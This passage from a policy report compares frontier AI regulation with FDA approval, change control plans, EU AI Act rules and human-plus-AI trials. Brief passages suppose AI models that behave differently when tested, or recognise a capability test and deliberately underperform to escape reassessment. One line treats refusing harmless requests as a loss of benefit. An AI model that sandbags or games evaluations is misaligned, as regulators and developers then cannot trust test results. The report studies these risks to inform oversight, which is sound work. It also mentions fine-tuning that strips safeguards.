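which is less than a third of the true figure. Running more tests would only give them a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Salvador uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal to warn that AI companies might cheat. Volkswagen had fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. In August 2015, an employee told regulators about it, defying instructions from supervisors. A model that had learned to behave differently during tests could be harder to catch than Volkswagen's software, because its developer might not know what it had learned, and then no employee could report it.

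Carpenter and Ezell suggest two partial remedies, studying a model's internal workings and testing it in more realistic settings. Salvador wants the regulator to have full access to the model and to repeat some of the company's experiments without announcing which ones. Keeping the choice secret is a good defence against a dishonest company, but it would do little about a model that recognises when it is being tested. Evidence from real use largely avoids this problem, which is a reason to rely on monitoring after release even more than device regulators do.

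### Whether approval has to wait for better tests

Despite these difficulties, Carpenter and Ezell present the fit between approval and frontier AI as a research agenda rather than "an impossibility result", because new policies or changes in the industry could create the missing conditions. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Under the US law of 1906, officials could remove a bad drug from the market but couldn't stop it from going on sale. Congress required a review of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators might learn similar lessons about definitions and tests from registration and reporting rules for AI. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that, with this gradual approach, the worst harms could come first and be hard to recover from.

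The AI Now Institute puts more emphasis on the knowledge that an approval process can produce. It argues that people knew little about how drugs worked before the FDA existed, and that companies did the research because they needed it to enter the market. On this view, good AI tests are scarce partly because no regulator requires them. The invented company above fits this argument, since the veto tripled what it would pay for a good test.

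The disaster behind the 1938 law supports the argument only up to a point. Salvador recounts that in 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died. An outside laboratory tested the liquid for toxicity only after doctors had reported deaths, and it found a poison used in antifreeze. The right test already existed but nobody had made the company run it, which is a kind of failure that a veto fixes very quickly.

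Evaluators already have usable tests for some frontier AI dangers of this sort, such as help with cyberattacks. For others, nobody knows what the right test would be, and giving regulators a veto won't immediately produce one. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's own standards depended on advances in pharmacology, statistics and cancer research that came partly from outside the agency. An early veto would make sense for the dangers that regulators can already test for. If it covered every danger, companies might pay for worthless tests.

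### Salvador's certification process

*Certified Safe* sets out what an approval process might look like in practice. Salvador bases it mainly on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and divides it into five phases, with a hypothetical federal agency controlling the gates between them:

1. **Ideation.** The developer discusses its plans with the agency. If it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations of training, it enters the full process.
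2. **Before training.** The developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the schedule and its safety and security measures, and predicts how well the model will perform at several points along the way.
3. **Training.** The agency compares the model with those predictions. If the model turns out far more capable than expected, the agency can require tighter security or pause the training. Meanwhile the two sides draw up a list of safety requirements and an experiment for each.
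4. **Showing compliance.** The developer runs the experiments, and the agency repeats a sample of them.
5. **After release.** The developer reports incidents and keeps testing the model, and the agency carries out inspections.

The permission to train directly addresses the problem of theft, because the agency checks security before there is a model to steal. At the end of the fourth phase, the agency issues a "deployment card" that states where and how the developer may offer the model. A model for trusted staff inside the company, for instance, might face fewer tests for bias than one for the public. The card comes close to a statement of intended use, because it would specify who may use the model and through what channel, but for a general-purpose model it would leave open what they use it for.

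The list of requirements is the plan's weak point. Aviation rules are very specific. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway on take-off. Salvador offers no such list for AI, and says a sufficient one would probably be longer than the whole report. The report grades twelve practical challenges and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval is unlikely to succeed without much more work. Two of the five are writing the list and proving that a model meets it. The others are unauthorised use (for example, inside the company), a computing threshold that becomes outdated, and possible harm to America's lead in AI. The plan shows convincingly where the gates could go, but it doesn't overcome Carpenter and Ezell's main objection.

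### Evidence of benefit and the case for judging particular uses

The FDA evaluates both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. The AI Now Institute wants AI regulators to do the same, because they can't judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms with evidence only of the harms. That would be a major change for AI policy, which mostly deals with risk. It would also be difficult, because the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease at a particular dose, while makers of general-purpose systems such as chatbots seldom make a claim specific enough to test.

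Chad Atalla, a scientist at Microsoft, said on the podcast with Carpenter that AI testing has no equivalent to the large final trials of a drug. Atalla thinks such trials would take too long for each release to wait for them, and would rather fund long-term studies that run in the background. In the meantime, developers could at least measure how often a system refuses harmless requests, a loss of benefit that a test for harm alone would miss.

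Medicine also has a second safeguard after approval, because doctors can decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute argues that AI has little of this protection, because the buyer is often an employer, a bank or a police force rather than the people the system affects. Such a buyer has less reason to reject a harmful product than a doctor with a duty to the patient.

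Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) also favours judging particular uses of AI. The company asked independent experts to compare eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Strict testing before release, as in aviation and medicine, gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, the results may be used more to identify risks than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft found genome editing and nanoscience especially instructive because their risks, like those of AI, vary with the application and are easier to assess once the application has been chosen. Microsoft sells AI products and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the AI Now Institute, which is far more critical of the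 industry, also thinks that FDA methods work best on applications.

The experts agreed that early design choices are hard to reverse. This is a problem for Carpenter and Ezell's hope that regulators can learn by experiment, because a badly designed first attempt might last for decades.

The case study on medical devices is more encouraging about learning over time. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (2025), Aboy and Minssen describe testing before sale as a way to establish a baseline for safety and effectiveness. Evidence from real use then helps to maintain and improve that baseline. On the Microsoft podcast, Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, added that such evidence can move a device into a lower risk category as well as a higher one. A frontier model could likewise start under strict controls that the regulator relaxes as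 evidence builds up. Minssen supports strict testing for devices that keep patients alive, sit inside the body or work in a new way. But he adds a condition that Carpenter and Ezell don't list, which is that the authorities must have enough staff and money to enforce the rules without long delays.

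## Change control plans and the updating of general-purpose models

Reviewing every new version of a product takes a lot of a regulator's time. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho et al., 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, companies had filed 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 US devices that had gone through premarket approval, or about 32 per device. Supplements are the applications companies must submit for significant changes. A change control plan can spare a maker many of these applications, because the FDA approves the planned updates together with the product. This makes the idea appealing for AI regulation, since developers of general-purpose models release new versions every few months.

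### What a plan contains

Congress gave change control plans a legal basis in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that fits a plan the FDA has approved. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the provision covers all kinds of devices and that plans are optional.

The statute sets two main conditions. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't sell a faulty product and promise to fix it later. A device that the FDA cleared by comparison with an earlier device, called its predicate, must also stay substantially equivalent to that predicate. Nobody can use an updated version as a predicate until the FDA has cleared that version separately. Otherwise unreviewed changes could carry over from one product to the next.

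The details are in non-binding guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 version has the same title and three parts. According to The FDA Group, which publishes an industry newsletter, the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy.

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists the maker's intended changes. The FDA wants a limited number of them, each specific enough to test. For the X-ray software, these changes might include retraining on more images of the same kind, accepting images from a new scanner, or improving accuracy for a group of patients that the original data covered poorly. The maker also says how often it will update the device, whether software or staff will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

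The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker fixes the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who develop the model. It compares each new version with both the original and the previous version, which helps catch a slow decline over several updates. If a version misses the pass mark, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

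In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests control the risks.

Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. In general it should also stay within the indications for use, the more detailed statement of which patients and conditions the device is for, because the FDA thinks it could seldom judge a change to the indications in advance. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

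The guidance uses hypothetical examples to show which changes a plan can cover. A company whose software analyses photographs of skin lesions may extend it to two more smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's minimum specification. The company needs a new submission to add support for a heat-sensing camera that the plan doesn't mention, or to offer a version to patients instead of doctors.

Another hypothetical case is directly relevant to general-purpose models. A hospital alarm detects when a patient's condition becomes unstable, and the maker has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add prediction to the device's indications but needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

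The FDA's rule works for medical devices because the maker has to claim a new ability before selling it. Chatbot users don't need such a claim to use a new ability. If a new version is better at finding security flaws, anyone can ask it to find some on the day it comes out, whatever the developer says the model is for.

### A plan in use

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that a company made under a change control plan to Fibresolve, software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the original neural network with a newer type.

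The company had to show that the new version's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) was above 30%, that its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out) was above 80%, and that neither had fallen by more than ten percentage points. It ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected 37 of the 83 and the old one 34, a gain of 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1). Specificity rose by 1.4 points. The update passed, since the data rule out a loss of ten points. They don't show that the new version is better, because a difference of three patients could easily be chance.

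This was a large technical change, with a new kind of network and new kinds of input. A plan could still cover it because the task stayed the same. Both versions answer the same yes-or-no question about the same sort of patient, so the company could score both against the same diagnoses. But if a company keeps testing updates on the same 300 patients, it gradually learns what works for that group, and the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

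### How many makers use plans

Few makers use change control plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Public documents listed the planned changes for 90% of the plans, but gave the testing protocol for 83% and the impact assessment for 72%, so for more than a quarter of the devices with plans, a hospital can't see the full plan that the FDA approved.

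Other counts are hard to reconcile with this one. Carvalho and colleagues found 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024, whereas *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 alone, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans that the FDA cleared in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 from 2024 already come to 50, more than Dabek and colleagues counted over three years. The FDA's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, so poor records probably explain part of the gap. All the counts show that most devices are authorised without a plan.

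The radiology review also found that the public summaries left out continuous monitoring and the drop in performance that would prompt retraining. Users can therefore learn which changes a maker may make but not what would prompt the maker to make them.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers are still unidentified. One plausible barrier is that a manufacturer has to know years ahead what it will want to change and how it will test the result. Manufacturers may also find the ordinary route quick enough, because clearance by comparison with an existing device typically takes only a few months. A frontier developer would have more reason to want a plan, since it could replace a model before a review of that length ended. But it would find a plan harder to write, because it often doesn't know what the next round of training will produce.

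### Swapping the language model in a summarising tool

The MHRA has examined this problem for a device built on a large language model. In its AI Airlock programme, the regulator works through difficult cases with companies before it writes rules. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a February 2026 meeting of regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers, and records the participants' views, not the regulator's policy. British law doesn't yet formally provide for change control plans, although the MHRA supports them.

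One of the cases was NHS Safe Summarisation, a tool that turns a patient's electronic records into a structured summary for a clinician. Its maker can change it in several places:

- the underlying language model
- the rules or workflow that control how the tool uses the model
- the background information the model receives
- the settings it runs with

Changing one part can alter how the others behave, so the size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. The participants thought a plan could probably cover refined prompts and minor workflow adjustments, if the maker documented them and performance stayed within agreed limits. Adding trusted documents to the background information might improve the tool but would still need a structured evaluation. They considered switching to a different version of the language model riskier and expected most such switches to fall outside a plan.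 *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* similarly interprets the FDA's 2025 guidance as giving no blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement".

This seems stricter than the treatment of Fibresolve, whose maker added a whole new network, but a summary can go wrong in more ways than Fibresolve's output, which is one of two answers. A summary can invent a fact, leave out an allergy or give too much weight to an old complaint. The same records may also produce a good summary on one run and a bad one on the next, so standard software tests, which rely on the same input giving the same output, don't work well. A maker could have a second AI system grade the summaries, but the participants warned that it might have the same blind spots as the first.

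When a company writes a plan to adopt its supplier's next language model, that model may not exist yet. The company can write a protocol for testing the replacement, but it can say almost nothing about the change itself, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's request for specific changes.

Even so, a plan of this kind might work for a summarising tool. The task is fixed, so clinicians could check the new model's summaries of a few hundred sets of records against set limits on invented facts and dangerous omissions. The participants' qualifier "in most cases" allows for this. Nobody could write the same protocol for the whole language model, because summarising patient records is only one of the things it does.

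Workshop participants also raised a problem that would be worse for general-purpose models. Several changes that are each too small to matter can together turn a device into something new. For instance, a maker might keep adjusting how its tool presents results until clinicians gradually stopped using their own judgement. The participants strongly agreed that makers should track the cumulative effect of changes, but nobody could say how large that effect should be before it triggers a new assessment.

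Test sets also become outdated. Eye2Gene, another of the cases, uses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye diseases, and its makers expect to add more genes over time. As they do, a fixed test set will become less representative of the product, but replacing it changes the standard the regulator agreed to.

The participants wanted the maker to state in its plan when it would return to an earlier version. They doubted that a hospital could always go back to working without AI, because its staffing and routines would have changed. A company that rents its language model can't go back to a version that the supplier has withdrawn.

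In another case, the participants saw a clear use for plans. DeepX AI makes a tool that helps to assess suspected skin cancers in pharmacies, but British data include too few patients with darker skin. The participants supported in principle a plan that lets a maker retrain its model to close such a gap as data arrive, within set performance limits. The maker knows about the gap when it writes the plan and can describe the fix.

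### One test and two hundred tests

An invented example shows what happens to a testing protocol when a product has many uses. Suppose a plan allows a company to retrain its X-ray detector if the lower 95% bound on sensitivity stays above 0.87. The new version finds 910 of 1,000 positive cases, a sensitivity of 0.91. The lower bound is

0.91 − 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.89,

so the update passes. If the company had tested only 100 positive cases, the same score would have given a lower bound of about 0.85, and the update would have failed. The rule makes the company pay for uncertainty, which gives it a reason to collect enough data.

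Now suppose that the developer of a general-purpose model has 200 such tests, which cover arithmetic, translation, refusal of dangerous requests and so on. Each has a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that a version as good as the old one still fails it 5% of the time. A version that is just as good on everything will fail 200 × 0.05 = 10 tests on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes them all is

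0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035,

or less than 1 in 25,000. Real tests overlap, so the failures would tend to come in clusters, but the average would still be ten. A developer that had to withhold any version with a failed test would hardly ever release an update.

Making each test harder to fail reduces false alarms but lets more real declines go undetected. With a false-alarm rate of 0.025% per test, an equally good version fails at least one of the 200 tests only about 5% of the time. But suppose the old version scored 91% on a 1,000-question test and the new version's true score is 89%. The original threshold catches this decline about 70% of the time, and the 0.025% threshold catches it about 12% of the time.

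The developer can restore the 70% chance of catching the two-point decline by using about 3,400 questions instead of 1,000. This is affordable when a computer marks the answers, but very expensive when tests need experts or volunteers. The developer could instead repeat every failed test with new questions and count only a second failure. An equally good version would then fail a test twice only 0.25% of the time, but the developer would catch the two-point decline only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

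Money and better statistics can therefore deal with much of the problem of numbers, but they don't help with something missing from the list, like the hospital alarm's unexpected ability to predict. General-purpose models gain such abilities more often than devices do, because developers train them on a huge range of material and can't foresee everything they will learn.

The tests also check only whether the new version is worse. That is enough for an X-ray detector, because higher sensitivity at the same false-alarm rate is always welcome. But a general-purpose model can become more dangerous by getting better at something, and a test for declines would count that improvement as a pass.

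### Declared and unforeseen changes in Europe

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* called on developers of foundation models to declare their planned changes in advance, and warned that companies could game such a system. A developer could describe its plans so broadly ("improvements to reasoning") that they covered almost anything, or split a large change into several small ones. With a medical device, the intended use limits broad descriptions, because even a vague plan has to fit a narrow purpose. Comparison with the original version limits the splitting of changes. A general-purpose model has no narrow intended use, so only the comparison would be available.

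The EU AI Act has a rule much like the American one, but for high-risk AI systems such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must repeat its conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial only if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) adds that when a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out at the first assessment are not substantial.

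Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act lacks clear criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, which it leaves to Commission guidelines. Suppose a company that sells hiring software writes in its first assessment that it will move to its supplier's next language model. It has foreseen the change in one sense, but it doesn't know how the new model will rank applicants. If that statement were enough to exempt the change, the exemption would be a weak control on updates. For many high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outsider does not always check the list of foreseen changes.

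This exemption doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such, because the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for them. The issue under the Act is instead who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen "only in exceptional circumstances". Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

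The threshold applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, says that anything the original developer does to its model after the main training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Modifiers often won't know how much computing power the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, they should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

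A relative threshold has odd results. A company that fine-tunes a model with 10²³ operations becomes a provider if the original training took 2 × 10²³, because it has used half the original amount. It does not become a provider if the original training took 10²⁶, because it has used only a thousandth, although the larger model is probably the more dangerous one to alter. A company could use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify that larger model and stay below the threshold. If it had trained its own model with the same amount, the Act would have presumed that the model posed systemic risk.

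The computing power used is a fair guide to how capable a newly trained model is likely to be, but a poor guide to how much a modification will change a model. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take little computing power, because the model already has the knowledge and only its behaviour has to change. Giving a model new tools, or more time to work on each answer, requires no training.

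The one-third rule lets a company work out its legal position before it starts modifying a model, without running any tests. If the law depended on how dangerous the modified model was, every small firm that fine-tuned a model would have to pay for specialist evaluations to learn whether the law applied to it. The rule is therefore a defensible way to decide who has a provider's duties, but it would be a bad way to decide whether somebody should test a model again. It also leaves a gap, because a company that uses little computing power to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model does not become a provider, and the original developer may never hear of the change.

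The FDA Group describes a related petition to the US FDA about models that process both images and text, which companies may sell to hospitals for fine-tuning on the hospitals' own data. The petition asks whether such a model is itself a device that needs clearance, and whether it is a component or a finished product.

### Triggers that react to measured capability

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, covers the most advanced models. It lists the circumstances in which signatories must reassess their models but, unlike a change control plan, does not limit what they may change.

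Before release, the developer writes a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable and names foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer
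- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or a near miss, with this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is as safe as one that has already passed. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of training.

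The Code also contains something close to a declaration of planned changes. In its report, the developer outlines the techniques it intends to use over the next six months, how future versions may differ in their abilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it plans to add. Officials can use this outline to prepare, but it is much weaker than a plan under FDA rules because it is high-level, includes no pass marks, and is subject to change under the Code.

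| Rule | What marks the limit | What happens beyond it | Who approves the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA change control plan | Listed changes that pass agreed tests, within the intended use | Usually a new submission | The FDA |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Changes foreseen at the first assessment | A new assessment, if compliance or the intended purpose is affected | The provider, or an outside body for some products |
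| Commission's one-third rule | Computing power that a modifier uses | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for its modification | Nobody; the number is fixed |
| Code of Practice | A material change in the model, its use or the evidence | A new assessment, before release if the change is deliberate | The developer |

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter also have doubts about relying on computing power. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The chairs and vice-chairs had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would face these duties, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They suggest that the Commission explore thresholds based on other factors, including capability.

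Some early company policies combined compute thresholds with time limits. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The time limits were meant to catch improvements that use little computing power, but they are crude because a model can change a great deal in one month or hardly at all in six.

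Suppose a developer trains its model further to handle spreadsheets better, and the model also becomes much better at breaking into computers. Under a plan that listed only the spreadsheet training and tests for declines in performance, the developer would see good results and release the update. The Code would require it to reassess the model before release because the model's abilities had changed. Such triggers have an advantage for general-purpose models because the developer doesn't need to have predicted the change, though someone still has to measure it. If the developer has no test for break-ins, or the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, neither the plan nor the Code would stop the release.

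Triggers based on material changes leave more to the developer's judgement than an FDA change control plan does. The developer decides whether a change is material, usually under pressure from an approaching launch date and competitors. Under an FDA plan, the regulator and the company agree on the pass mark before either has seen a result, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

A regulator could use that part of the device system when setting a trigger for reassessing general-purpose models. It could agree with the developer that a full reassessment is required whenever a model scores more than five percentage points higher on a given hacking test than the last fully assessed version. If the developer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates that each added four points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering a reassessment.

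## Testing people and AI together

A hacking benchmark that could trigger a reassessment measures what a model does alone. Good Machine Learning Practice also calls for evidence about how people and the model perform together. Transparency guidance from the MHRA (2024) and its American and Canadian counterparts builds on the same principle, since clinicians can't work well with a tool if they don't know its limits.

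Reader studies and randomised trials are the two main ways device makers measure how well people and AI perform together. Researchers have used similar experiments to test whether general-purpose models help people, and whether they help people do harm.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software. Suppose a company recruits 15 radiologists and collects 300 old chest X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. Each radiologist reads half of the images with the software and half without it. Several weeks later, when they have had time to forget the images, they read them all again with the halves swapped. The company then compares how many collapsed lungs they found and how many false alarms they raised with and without the software.

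Every radiologist works in both conditions, so differences in skill between radiologists largely cancel out, and the company gets 4,500 readings for each condition from only a few people. The study is also safe, because nobody uses the answers to treat patients.

The readers know that too, however, and may take more or less care than they would at work. A third of the images show a collapsed lung, far more than in ordinary work, which keeps the readers alert. The study is also too short to reveal over-reliance that develops slowly.

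### The MASAI trial

A randomised trial in clinical practice avoids most of these problems but is much slower and larger. One of the strongest for a machine learning device is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas, The ASCO Post reported. The trial therefore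 tested a whole screening process, in which software replaced the second radiologist for many of the women.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are cancers that the screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group (HealthDay, 2026).

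That is 12% fewer, but it amounts to only about 82 women against 93. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is

0.88 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) ≈ 0.65 to 1.18,

so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AusDoc's headline is stronger than the evidence. But MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means that the researchers set out to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and they succeeded.

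The other results favour the software more clearly. Epocrates reported that sensitivity was significantly higher with the software than with standard reading, where it was 73.8%, and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists did 44% less reading and screening found 29% more cancers. For a screening programme short of radiologists, this is good evidence for changing the method.

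The evidence applies to screening in which two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a country where one radiologist normally reads each one, the software would not replace a second reader, so the saving would be smaller and the comparison would be with one reader instead of two.

### Members of the public with chatbots

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a similar comparison that Oxford researchers ran with large language models. Lead author Andrew Bean and his colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people medical scenarios written by doctors. One was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a general practitioner or going to hospital.

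In one study, researchers randomly assigned participants to use either a language model or traditional sources, such as web searches or their own judgement. The people with the model made no better decisions than the control group, even though the models had performed well when the researchers gave them standard tests with no human user.

The team found three causes. People often didn't know which facts the model needed. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. And the answers often mixed good and bad advice, which people struggled to tell apart.

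The participants were not ill, which limits what the trial can show. Someone with a real headache can answer a follow-up question that the written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to describe the symptoms well. Later models may be better at prompting users for missing facts, but only another trial with people could confirm that this leads to better decisions.

### Why the two parts don't give the result

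It might seem possible to work out a team's performance from separate tests of the person and the model. Suppose that a person alone chooses correctly in 70% of cases and a chatbot with all the facts does so in 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. Both are then right in 63% of cases, only the chatbot in 27%, only the person in 7%, and neither in 3%. If the person keeps any answer that the chatbot agrees with, the team is right in

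0.63 + 0.27*g* + 0.07(1 − *b*)

of cases. Here *g* is how often the person accepts good advice that contradicts a wrong first guess, and *b* is how often the person accepts bad advice that contradicts a right one.

A perfect judge of advice (*g* = 1, *b* = 0) would reach 97% accuracy. Someone who accepts good advice 30% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time would reach about 75%, hardly better than without the chatbot. If the same person also leaves out an important symptom, lowering the chatbot's accuracy to 60%, the team's accuracy falls to 61%, which is worse than the person would have done alone.

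A benchmark provides only the 90% figure. The other numbers depend on who the users are, how the product presents its answers and how much the users trust it, so researchers have to measure them in studies where people use the product.

### Experienced software developers

People can also be wrong about whether AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers fixed the list before the coin flip so that AI couldn't appear to raise output just by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

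| | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
| --- | --- |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured over 246 tasks | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. Screen recordings helped the researchers look for explanations. They found evidence that five of 21 possible factors contributed to the slowdown.

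The developers in this study knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used its main AI tool before. The result therefore doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. Earlier experiments with small artificial tasks had found that AI saved time. All these results can be right, because the same model can slow down an expert working on a familiar project and save time for a programmer writing a short standard program.

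In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first study and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and METR considers both unreliable and probably too low.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Other developers worked on something else while an AI agent did the task, so they found it hard to report how long the task had taken.

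MASAI didn't have this difficulty, because radiologists had an established way of working without the software and the women could not choose their group. Control groups for general-purpose models get harder to find as AI becomes part of ordinary work. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't select.

Surveys are an easier but poor alternative. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the change in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first experiment, in which developers had been wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

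### Uplift studies and the reversed result

An uplift study has the same design as these trials, but for dangerous uses the developer hopes the model makes no difference. One group gets the model and the other has only the internet. Both groups attempt a task that someone planning serious harm would need to do, or a safer substitute for it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on biology tasks without human guidance. Half of them could use leading models with the safety filters switched off. Few people in either group completed the core tasks (5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without), but the model group got further on most of the intermediate steps.

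Many experts had expected a bigger effect, because one leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result was very different on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often scored even higher, so people were again not getting as much from the models as they could. A regulator that had seen only one of these two studies would have a misleading picture of the risk.

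A study that is too small hurts a device maker, who needs to show an effect, but can help an AI developer, who hopes to find none. The device maker's trial will probably fail to show that the product helps, so the product may not reach the market. The developer's uplift study will probably find no significant difference, which looks like evidence of safety. In the laboratory trial, only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result doesn't rule out that models more than double a novice's chance of success.

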